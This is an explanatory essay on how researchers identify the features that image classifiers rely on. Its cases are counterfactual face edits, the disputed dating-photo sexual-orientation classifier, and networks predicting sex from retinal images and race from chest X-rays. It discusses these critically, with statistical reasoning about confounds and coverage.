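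The small gain also suggests that the coordinates don't work mainly by encoding the classifier's output. The full generator takes that output as an input, so one of its coordinates could in principle encode "young" and change everything associated with it. The ordinary generator never receives the output, yet its coordinates flip the classification of nearly as many faces.

Training the generator with the classifier mattered much more for leaves and wild cats, where an ordinary generator may fail to draw the details that decide the label. In photographs of the retina, it raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 100%. For cats and dogs, even the full system flipped only a quarter of the labels, and it needed 40 features to flip 94%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals.

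A single list also hides differences between faces. The five features that most affected one person's age label were not the ones with the largest average effect over all faces.

### Flipping 95% of labels with 10% coverage

The 93.9% flip rate measures the effect of editing the ten features. It does not mean that they explain about 94% of the age classifier, because edits can have a large effect even when coverage is small, as in the earlier symmetry example.

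Suppose that a classifier's score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the label changes at 0. Suppose also that *k* independent features each have a weight of *w*, and that an editor moves every one of them by *d* standard deviations in the helpful direction. Then

$$\text{shift in score}=k\,w\,d,\qquad \text{coverage}=k\,w^2$$

With ten features, a weight of 0.1 each and edits of two standard deviations, the score moves by 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2. This flips every face whose score is within 2 of the boundary, or about 95% of faces, but coverage is only 10 × 0.1² = 10%. If the weights were 0.3, coverage would be 90% and the same edits would flip practically every face. A flip rate above 90% can therefore occur with very different amounts of coverage.

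The gap arises because the edits all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. In ordinary photographs, a person with thick eyebrows may also wear glasses and lipstick, and the effects partly cancel.

Lang and colleagues accurately call their test one of "sufficiency", since changing the features was enough to switch the label on those images. They report no regression that would measure coverage. The full system's style coordinates would be a poor basis for one because the generator computes them partly from *C*(*x*), so the regression would be predicting the classifier's output from itself. Coordinates from the ordinary generator would avoid this problem, as would separate measurements of eyebrows, glasses and hair.

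### Edits that change more than their name

Flip rates can also mislead if an edit changes more than its name describes. Participants in the StylEx study described the most prominent change they saw, so their answers wouldn't reveal a smaller change that came with it. Because the search selects for large effects, it could even favour coordinates that change two relevant things at once.

Newer methods mostly edit faces with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses one that follows written instructions. A model that handles both text and images first lists properties a face can have, such as "beard", with subtypes such as "full beard". The diffusion model then applies each property to sample photographs, and the program keeps the properties that change the classifier's score most. Nobody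 has to name the features afterwards, but the search cannot find a feature missing from the list.

For an age classifier, their top ten features were eyebrows, makeup, type of moustache, teeth, lip volume, lip colour, eyelashes, type of beard, facewear and headwear. Skin pigmentation and hair colour, both prominent on the StylEx list, are absent. The two studies explained different networks, so both lists could be right, but features found for one age classifier may not carry over to another.

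Fifty people rated how well the edits left the rest of the picture unchanged, and the average for faces was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Kazimi and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum, which is generous for a score so close to the midpoint. They acknowledge that some edits change several things at once, which could affect the classifier's scores. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes a related problem, that earlier methods relying on pretrained decoders can produce counterfactual images that drift away from the original photograph.

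Kazimi and colleagues also found pairs of features that had a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. In one example, changing either the lip colour or the eye makeup barely moved the classifier's score, while changing both shifted it strongly towards "young". This could mean that the network combines the two features, but if the displayed scores are probabilities, it could equally come from converting raw scores into probabilities. Suppose each change adds 2 to a raw score that starts at −4. The probability of "young" begins at 2%, rises to 12% with either change and reaches 50% with both, even though the two effects on the raw score just add up. Comparing the raw scores would show which explanation is right.

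### Flips that fool only one network

An edited face can flip a classifier's label without showing a reason that a person would recognise. Classifiers can change their answer after alterations too small for people to see, called adversarial examples, and a program that searches for any edit that flips the label may find one. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested four diffusion-based methods for this problem. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and checked whether the edited images flipped its answer too. An edit that works only because of quirks in the first network's weights should fail on the second.

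The table gives the share of attempts that flipped the original classifier, then the share of those flips that also flipped the imitation. For the last column, the researchers had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling in the training photographs.

| Method | Smiling | Blond hair | Smiling, with planted tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% / 98% | 51% / 80% | 34% / 56% |
| DiME | 100% / 91% | 92% / 64% | 89% / 12% |
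| FastDiME | 100% / 78% | 75% / 52% | 58% / 15% |
| SCE | 81% / 93% | 91% / 98% | 94% / 100% |

With the planted tag, DiME changed the original classifier's decision in 89% of attempts, but only about 11% of all attempts changed both networks' decisions. SCE, the researchers' own method, does much better on this test. The test favors SCE, though, because it uses another imitation of the classifier, and SCE searches for its edits on a smoothed imitation. StylEx is probably less prone to DiME's problem than methods that search for a new edit for every photograph, because it changes the same coordinates in many faces and people can see what changed.

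SCE can also look for a second edit that differs from the first. For blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed how male or female the face looked. Either edit alone switched the label. With only the first edit, the explanation would have included hair but missed the classifier's reliance on gender.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, focused on separating such features. They trained a hair-colour classifier on photographs in which gender predicted blond hair 98% of the time. Methods that move every face in one direction, from "blond" to "not blond", tend to change the hair, makeup and gender together. One of these methods, DAE, passed the imitation test, with 95% of its flips carrying over, but its images did little to help separate hair from gender. When the researchers used them to retrain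 the classifier, errors on a balanced test set fell by only 5% on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, DiDAE, describes a photograph using components from a large pretrained vision model. It moves one component to the highest or lowest value seen in real photographs and redraws the image. When ranking components, the researchers count a flip only if the real classifier switches its label and a check of the new image confirms that the intended component moved in the right direction. Other components may also have moved.

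To choose which components to test, they fit a regression that comes close to measuring coverage:

$$\min_{\beta,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\beta^{\top}a_i+b-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here $a_i$ contains the components of image *i*, $y_i$ is the classifier's score for one class minus its score for the other, and the last term pushes most of the weights in $\beta$ to zero. Dividing the average squared error by the variance of $y_i$ would give the remainder, which is the fraction of that variance a short list of components leaves unexplained. Bender and colleagues use the regression only to make a shortlist, then rank the shortlisted components by the number of flips.

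They tried this ranking on object classifiers, including one that separates freight cars from passenger cars. One influential component was automatically labeled "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it responded to a view straight down a receding track, not to rails in general. Someone who measured its coverage by marking every photograph with rails would have measured a different feature.

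### Faces built from measured shapes

All these generators learned from photographs, so someone has to check afterwards what each edit changed. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) instead used a generator whose features the researchers had defined in advance. They started from 3D scans of 357 people and recorded each face's shape as the positions of 4,735 points. A regression separated the effects of sex, age and ethnicity from what was particular to each person. The generator could then show the same person at 25 and at 80, for example, or change the shape of a face without changing its skin.

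Fourteen people judged how similar random faces looked to four colleagues they knew. On each trial, they saw six faces, picked the one most like one of the colleagues, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each person completed 1,800 trials per colleague.

Daube and colleagues also trained five networks of the same basic design on millions of generated faces. Three learned to tell individuals apart, and one of these also learned to classify properties such as age, emotion and viewing angle. The other two were autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few hundred numbers and redraw it from them. One autoencoder always redrew the face from the front, whatever the original angle. For each network, the researchers used linear regression to predict each participant's ratings from the activations in the most compressed layer, then tested the predictions on trials they had not used for fitting.

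A regression on the shape parameters alone predicted the ratings about as well as the best network. The front-view autoencoder had only an estimated 75% probability of being better, and all three networks trained to recognise individuals did worse than the shape parameters. Adding the shape parameters to either autoencoder's activations did not improve predictions, which suggests that the activations already contained the relevant shape information. Skin texture did not predict the ratings, so likeness to a colleague seems to depend on different features from attractiveness.

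The researchers then ran a kind of regression missing from StylEx, using the shape parameters to predict the ratings that had been predicted from each network. The match was closest for the autoencoders, whose regressions also weighted the same parts of the face as people did.

These results fall short of showing how much of an identity classifier a few features can explain. The ratings came from a regression that the researchers had fitted to human judgments, not from the networks themselves, and the autoencoders produce pictures rather than labels. The list of features is also long, since the regression used 355 shape components. The generator can vary each of them separately, but most have no everyday name. Daube and colleagues suspect that the networks trained only to tell individuals apart rely on a few isolated features. If so, a short list might describe those classifiers well, but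 it would differ from the list that describes how people judge faces.

The researchers also tested a much simpler model, which predicted the ratings from 512 patterns of pixel brightness and colour. It came close to the autoencoders on front-facing pictures. They then asked 12 other people to recognise the colleagues in faces turned 30 degrees to the side, aged to 80 or changed to the opposite sex. In some pictures they exaggerated the shape features that had mattered to the first group, and in others the remaining features. People recognised the colleagues more often when the relevant features were exaggerated, and the front-view autoencoder matched their answers best overall. The pixel model did well on the aged faces but poorly on the turned ones. The shape parameters predicted people's answers to the turned faces better than either autoencoder, but they had an advantage because they describe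 the head in three dimensions and so stay the same when it turns.

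## The dispute over predicting sexual orientation from dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018) reported a classifier that sorted photographs from a US dating website by whether the person was gay or straight. They attributed its success largely to face shape. Critics found that a short list of visible habits, such as wearing eyeshadow, predicted the same label about as well among women. All these results describe photographs that people chose to post on particular websites, and they can't be used to learn anything about the person in a picture.

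### A simple model on top of a face-recognition network

The study used 35,326 photographs of white Americans. Leuner (2019) rebuilt the classifier and describes it in *A Replication Study*. VGG-Face, a convolutional network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, turns each cropped face into 4,096 numbers, and a standard compression method reduces these to 500. A logistic regression, which works like the linear probes described earlier, turns the 500 numbers into a probability. Wang and Kosinski trained only this last step on the dating photographs, separately for men and women.

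The accuracy measure, AUC, compares pairs of people, one labeled gay and one labeled straight. It is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives the person labeled gay the higher probability of being gay, so random guessing would score 0.5. With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five, it was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. People who judged the same photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

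These figures are less decisive than they sound. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 53 would be straight. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticise studies of this kind for removing the social context and for forcing sexual orientation into two categories.

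Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay or straight. In these averages, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They connected this with prenatal hormone theory, which attributes both sexual orientation and such facial differences to hormone levels before birth. They also noticed differences in grooming, including eye makeup and facial hair.

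Kosinski and Wang's best evidence that facial shape is predictive came from a second classifier that received only the positions of facial landmarks. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and people cannot easily change the shape of their jaw. Kosinski and Wang add that a network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs should rely on fixed features. They also note that their heat maps highlighted the face and not the background, but this does not rule out the use of glasses or eyeshadow, which are also on the face.

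### Seven questions about appearance

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suspected that the classifier had learned how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, including "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?", along with questions about gender and sexual orientation.

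Their simplest rule takes one lesbian and one straight woman and guesses that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight. If both or neither wear it, the rule flips a coin. For any yes-or-no feature, such a rule has an accuracy of

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_1-p_2|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two groups that have the feature. Eyeshadow gave 63%, so the share of women who wore it must have differed by about 26 percentage points. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian gave only 51%. Very tall women were about four times as common among lesbians in the survey, but they made up just 2% of them.

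The accuracy rose to 70% with six more questions, about makeup in general, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking how one looks in glasses, and working outdoors. Wang and Kosinski's network had reached 71% for women from one photograph.

The match holds only for women and only for one photograph. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the network did much better. The survey answers also came from different people than the photographs did, and they describe what someone usually does, which a particular picture may not show. The survey did find differences among men, including that straight men were 35% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache.

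Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also proposed that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, while one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower and straight women higher, facial landmarks will shift in the way that Wang and Kosinski attributed to anatomy.

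VGG-Face retains information about pose and expression. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained classifiers on its output that distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and identified which faces were turned to the right in 576 test images without error. This undermines the argument that a face-recognition network keeps only fixed facial features, although the regression that predicted sexual orientation from the network's output may have given little weight to pose and smiling.

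Kosinski and Wang reply that the privacy risk would remain even if all the differences came from grooming and lifestyle, since people make many of these choices unconsciously. That is a fair point about privacy, but it leaves open which features the classifier used.

### The replication with blurred photographs

Leuner collected 20,910 photographs from dating websites, this time of people from many countries, and trained three kinds of classifier. The first two copied Wang and Kosinski's. The third received each face blurred to a 5 × 5 grid of colours, in which no eye, nose or jaw is recognisable. The table gives the AUC for one photograph per person.

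| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Face, through VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5 × 5 grid of colours | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Leuner's replication reproduced the basic finding but differed in the details. Wang and Kosinski's classifiers did better for men, while Leuner's did better for women. In the original study, the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part. In the replication, it was among the least useful parts, and the eyes were the most useful. If the classifiers had found a stable anatomical difference in the jaw, it should have shown up in both datasets.

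A classifier could have succeeded on the blurred photographs partly by learning which website each one came from, a cue that involves neither anatomy nor grooming. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating website, while over 90% of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner mentions that websites may compress pictures differently, and that some people may use a phone while others pose in a studio.

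Leuner also tested the camera-angle explanation by correlating head angle with the label. For the up-and-down angle, the correlation was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men, and Leuner concludes that head pose is not correlated with sexual orientation. That conclusion is too strong, because weak correlations can matter when the classifiers themselves are weak. If the angles follow bell curves, this angle alone would give an AUC of about 0.56 for women and 0.52 for men. The landmarks achieved a much higher 0.72 for women.

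Sideways tilt had a higher correlation for men, 0.16, or an AUC of about 0.59. But tilting a face within the picture doesn't change the distances between its landmarks, so it can't directly explain the landmark result. Camera angle alone therefore seems too weak to explain the shape differences in this dataset, from which Leuner had already removed faces pointing more than 10 degrees up or down. Smiling, which also moves landmarks, remains a possible explanation.

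### Glasses, beards and six portraits

To check whether the network depended on facial hair, Leuner selected photographs so that exactly half of the men in each group had it, then retrained the classifier. Leuner did the same for glasses in a separate test. The AUC was about 0.67 in both tests, compared with 0.68 before.

The result for glasses is less informative than it seems. Gay and straight men in this dataset wore them equally often, in about 20% of photographs, so there was no difference for balancing to remove. Among women, 20% of the gay group and 4% of the straight group wore glasses, and that difference alone is enough for an AUC of 0.58. But Leuner left women out of the test because so few straight women wore glasses.

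Facial hair was more common among straight men (57%) than gay men (44%), and this difference alone gives an AUC of 0.565. The classifier evidently did not need this difference, but could still have relied on it in the original data, because a retrained classifier can switch to other features when one stops being useful.

The closest thing to an intervention used portraits of three people, each photographed once with glasses and once without. The camera angle and either facial hair or makeup also differed between the two photographs. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave both photographs of each person the same label. Leuner calculates that this would happen 0.2% of the time by chance, and concludes that the classifiers are invariant to such changes.

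The calculation assumes that every label is an independent coin flip. Even a classifier that reacts strongly to glasses would often repeat its label, because the rest of the face is the same and, as Leuner notes, so are the lighting, background and colour of clothing. Leuner reports labels, not probabilities, so glasses could have moved a score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the reported result. An effect of that size would matter a great deal across thousands of photographs.

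### Brightness and the edge of the picture

Dawei Wang, a different Wang from the co-author of the original study, measured presentation in the photographs themselves. His dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (Wang, 2022), used software to score the faces in 10,162 photographs of men and 21,600 of women from a US dating website on 12 attributes: six facial expressions, three head angles, glasses, open eyes and smiling.

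These attributes gave an AUC of 0.609 for women and 0.551 for men. A copy of Wang and Kosinski's classifier reached 0.702 and 0.662 on the same people. Guessing would give 0.5, and the attributes' improvement over that was 54% of the classifier's for women and 31% for men. Smiling alone gave an AUC of 0.576 for women and 0.544 for men. The list did not include makeup, hair or beards, so a better list would probably have come closer to the classifier's AUC.

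Dawei Wang then covered the centre of every photograph with a rectangle and retrained the classifier for each of 29 rectangle sizes. The AUC stayed above chance even when only a thin border, 3.3% of the picture, remained. In the dissertation, Wang describes the effects as large and converts the results with half the picture covered into differences of 2.3 standard deviations for women and 1.6 for men. Those can't be differences between the groups' scores, because even the AUC of 0.70 for the uncovered photographs corresponds to only about 0.75 standard deviations.

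Gay men's photographs were also brighter on average than straight men's, and lesbians' were darker than straight women's. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might darken straight men's skin, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed to outdoor work and suntans. But Dawei Wang found that the background differed in brightness by about as much as the face. Hormones and suntans wouldn't affect the background, so differences in lighting, location or photo editing are more likely explanations. Sexual orientation accounted for less than 1% of the variation in brightness between people. The journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), reports that three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel, were still enough to predict sexual orientation better than chance.

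The article concludes that the algorithm used these differences in presentation. The tests with covered pictures support a weaker claim, because each test used a new classifier trained on the altered photographs. They show that the border contains information about the label, but a classifier given the whole face may not use that information.

### Equal accuracy from different features

Leuner's table shows that classifiers can be about equally accurate while using different features. The landmark classifier and the colour classifier have almost the same AUC for both sexes, but the first received distances without any colours and the second received colours with almost no shape. Similarly, the seven survey questions show that an AUC of about 0.7 among women is possible without using the shape of the face, but a network with that accuracy may use eyeshadow, jaws or both.

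A calculation shows how little two equally accurate scores need to have in common. Suppose that one score comes from a list of features and another from a network, that each has an AUC of 0.70, and that both follow bell curves of equal width within each group. If the scores are related only through the label, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}=0.12$$

where *d* is the distance between the group averages, here 0.74 standard deviations. The list's score would then cover 0.12², or 1.5%, of the variance in the network's. If the two scores were identical, it would cover 100%, and the accuracies would be the same in both cases.

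Combining the scores would distinguish these cases. Two scores related only through the label would reach an AUC of 0.77 together, while two identical scores would stay at 0.70. This test requires both scores for the same people, which the survey could not provide. Dawei Wang had both but compared only their accuracies. By the formula used earlier for attractiveness ratings, the 12 attributes could account for anywhere from 0% to about 97% of the network's output for the women in his data.

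Regressing the network's score on the attributes would replace that range with a number. Adding glasses or eyeshadow to thousands of photographs and rerunning the same classifier, much as StylEx did for perceived gender, would test whether the classifier uses these features. Any variation in the score that the attributes left unexplained would not necessarily come from face shape, because it would also include the effects of hairstyle, necklines and camera quality.

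## Sex and race read from medical images

Critics of the dating-photograph classifier could suggest many features it might be using, such as eyeshadow or a smile, because anyone can see them. Medical images offer fewer obvious candidates. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye and a patient's race from a chest X-ray, tasks that specialists generally considered close to impossible. Researchers therefore had to start with the network's predictions and then work out which features it might be using.

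### Sex in photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the photographs show the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from the disc; and the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The networks predicted sex, as well as age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors for heart disease.

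The AUC for sex (the share of man-woman pairs ranked correctly) was 0.97 in two groups of new patients, 12,026 from the UK and 999 from the US. Both groups came from the same sources as the training photographs, so accuracy could be lower elsewhere.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the parts of the image behind each prediction using soft attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each part. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 of the resulting heat maps for each task, without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, 71% the vessels and 50% nonspecific areas. For systolic blood pressure, 98% highlighted the vessels, which makes medical sense. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks that were less powerful than the ones with the AUC of 0.97. The larger networks may also have used other parts of the image.

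Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, avoided this problem with a network that produces its own map. A BagNet scores each small patch of the photograph separately and averages the results:

$$S=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}s(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is patch *p*, $s(x_p)$ is the evidence it provides for one sex, and *P* is the number of patches. Such a network can't use the distance between the optic disc and the macula, or any other relation between distant parts of the eye. It still did as well as Inception-v3, the type of network Poplin and colleagues used, so small details are enough to predict sex.

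The optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula for "female". The BagNet researchers had narrowed down the location considerably, but according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, they said the specific differences within these areas were still unknown.

### How much the eye measurements recover

Delavari and colleagues used heat maps and similar tools only as a source of ideas. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs, listed the features it might be using, and measured them in 100 new photographs. They then retested the statistically significant differences in another 400.

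Five small differences remained, each between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. The area around the optic disc was darker in men. Men's vessels also had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper retina on the temple side. If the measurements follow bell curves, any one of these differences alone would give an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58.

Independent measurements that differ by $d_1, d_2, \dots$ standard deviations can together separate the groups by

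$$d=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots}$$

For these five, that is 0.55 standard deviations, or an AUC of 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, because vessels with more branches also tend to have more branching points and a greater total length.

The procedure may have missed other differences. With 50 photographs of each sex, the first test would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about a third of the time. The network's training data also came from older people, whose average age was 57 in one part of the data and 82 in the other, while the people whose eyes the researchers measured had an average age of 43.

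A longer list of measurements identifies sex more accurately. Delavari and colleagues describe a study in which Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements between men and women. Those that differed, which concerned the vessels, the optic disc and the area around it, together identified sex with 77.9% accuracy. The network's AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% if its scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width and there are as many men as women. The measurements would then achieve roughly two-thirds of the network's improvement over guessing. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different photographs, and it may be too high because Yamashita and colleagues did not correct for testing so many measurements at once.

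The measurements could account for even less of the network's score. If they were related to the score only through the patient's sex, a list that predicts sex this accurately would account for about 24% of the variance in the score. If the network instead combined the same measurements optimally with independent evidence, the list would account for about 58%.

Some of the remainder may come from outside the vessels. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that RETFound, a large network for retinal images, was worse at recognising disease when the researchers altered the background between the vessels. If networks that predict sex also use the background, even a perfect description of the vessels would leave part of their output unexplained.

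### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and included only Asian, Black and White patients. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99. It was still 0.96 to 0.98 when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another.

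The researchers tested possible explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from the proposed factor alone, and they measured how well a network predicted race when that factor could no longer help it much. The table gives the AUCs.

| Possible explanation | Race predicted from it alone | Network without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar index |
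| Diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.94 among patients with no findings |
| Bone density | 0.50, using average tissue brightness | 0.94 to 0.96 with bright areas clipped |
| Breast density, in mammograms | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | Not tested |

The network had an AUC of 0.81 on mammograms. For predictions made without the images, adding the patient's age to breast density raised the AUC to 0.61.

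Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images lost much of their accuracy only once the images were visibly very blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images stayed accurate even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. Predictions from images of only 4 × 4 pixels were still better than chance.

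Some of these explanations deserve another look, because clipping, which here limits pixel brightness to 60%, can leave information about bone in the image. Suppose lung tissue has a brightness of 20, a thin rib 70 and a dense rib 80. A limit of 60 removes the difference between the ribs, but both still stand out from the lung, and any bone darker than 60 is unchanged. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to check how much bone remained.

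Disease may matter more than the table implies. A network the researchers trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. The main article lists this figure without explaining it. Some of the drop could be because balanced datasets are usually smaller.

According to the paper's abstract, the networks do not rely on proxies for race. The discussion section is more cautious and leaves open that several features together could be partly responsible, which fits the evidence better.

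### Eight medical classifiers and a panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx, the image generator trained around a classifier, to eight medical tasks, including predicting sex and race. They moved each of the generator's coordinates up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. They kept a coordinate if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in roughly 10% of the images from each class or 20% of those from one class. They adjusted these percentages until about ten features per classifier remained. A feature could therefore qualify even if it had little effect on most images.

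A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers then tried to name and explain the features. The table gives the main results.

| Classifier | AUC | Features that raised the prediction | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, outer eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin, outer eye | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
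| | | Thicker eyeliner | Confound |
| High blood sugar, outer eye | 0.70 | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly new |
| | | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Effect of patient selection |
| Smoking, retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| High blood pressure, retina | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known sign |
| Male sex, retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | New, opposite to earlier research |
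| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart, prominent aorta | Known signs |
| | | Image exposure | Likely confound |
| Black race, chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Unresolved |
| | | Less upper lung volume, lower collarbones | Likely confounds |

The eyeliner result shows how researchers can trace a confound. Lang and colleagues had also trained the haemoglobin classifier to predict sex. When they added eyeliner, the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of being female both rose. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the network could use makeup as a sign of sex.

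The result for sex is harder to interpret. Earlier research suggested that the vessels beneath the retina would be more visible in women, but making them more visible raised the probability of "male". The panel suspected that the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. Lang and colleagues report that more pigment raised the probability of "female". Pigment usually darkens the picture, yet Delavari and colleagues found that the area around the optic disc was darker in men. The two findings come from different people and may concern different parts of the eye, but they don't yet give a single account of what the networks use.

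The table probably makes the classifiers look easier to explain than they were. One expert in each field chose which features the panel discussed, partly by whether the change was clear and physiologically plausible. Lang and colleagues also found changes that the experts could see but not describe. Like the earlier StylEx study of faces, this study did not measure coverage.

### Bones and collarbones

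The results on bone seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the X-ray contains other evidence of race. In Lang and colleagues' study, making the bones more conspicuous raised the predicted probability of Black race, which shows that one particular network responds to that edit. Gichoya and colleagues' networks did almost as well with the bright areas clipped, which shows that a network can do without some of the information in bone. The edit in Lang and colleagues' study may also have changed the contrast of the whole picture, in which case the network might have responded to contrast rather than to bone itself.

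Studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups, but Lang and colleagues caution that these differences are not necessarily biological. Nutrition and environmental exposure can also affect bone, and the researchers' data could not separate these causes.

The collarbone result may have more to do with how hospitals take X-rays. The X-ray beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand. For sicker patients in bed, staff often use a portable machine that sends the beam from front to back, which makes the collarbones appear higher. In this dataset, 75.9% of White patients' images were taken from front to back, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. The panel had expected the reverse, because Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation. A network that had learned the dataset's pattern would associate high collarbones with White patients,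 as this one did.

By the formula for yes-or-no features in the previous section, beam direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.54 for telling Black and White patients' images apart, far below 0.96. Recording settings can affect an image in other ways, however. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned which hospital an X-ray came from. Recognizing the hospital is unlikely to be the main way networks identify race, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks remained accurate when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

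### One signal everywhere or many weak ones

An AUC of 0.97 could come from many weak features. Disease labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. By the formula for combining independent measurements, about 45 independent features of that strength would together reach 0.97. Removing any one would leave the AUC at about 0.97, so testing the features one at a time could reject all 45 as explanations even if the network used every one.

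Another experiment by Gichoya and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which the 45 independent features are spread evenly over the image. They divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid and found that, in most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. With evenly spread features, a ninth would contain only about five of them and give an AUC of 0.73. The result fits better with a property that repeats across much of the image, such as its texture or grey tones.

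Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the grey values themselves reveal race in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. A classifier can predict race to some extent without the shape of a rib or lung, using only a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each shade of grey and discards their positions. Grey values can't be the whole explanation, though, because networks still did well when trained on images put through a high-pass filter, which removes most differences in overall brightness.

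Such a property is difficult to name even when researchers know it exists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) still cites race in medical images as a signal that people cannot see, and as a reason to develop better methods for locating the evidence networks use. The histogram result also means that finding the right location may not be enough, because the distribution of grey values has no single location.

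Gichoya and colleagues say that networks trained to recognise diseases appear to use race, but their experiments tested only whether networks can predict it. Differences in error rates between groups are weak evidence that a network uses race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models for chest X-rays, each of which reported a disease when its score passed a threshold shared by all patients. Within one hospital, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups, but the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones did not. The same pattern appeared in models built on a network with random weights. A gap in false alarm rates can therefore arise even if the network never learned to recognise race, although a classifier trained on random features could still pick up some information about it.

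### Why some signals were easier to name

A classifier's accuracy had little to do with how easily experts could explain it. The smoking classifier had an AUC of only 0.71, but the panel recognised wider veins immediately because doctors already associate them with smoking. The race classifier was much more accurate, but the explanation for its clearest feature remained unresolved.

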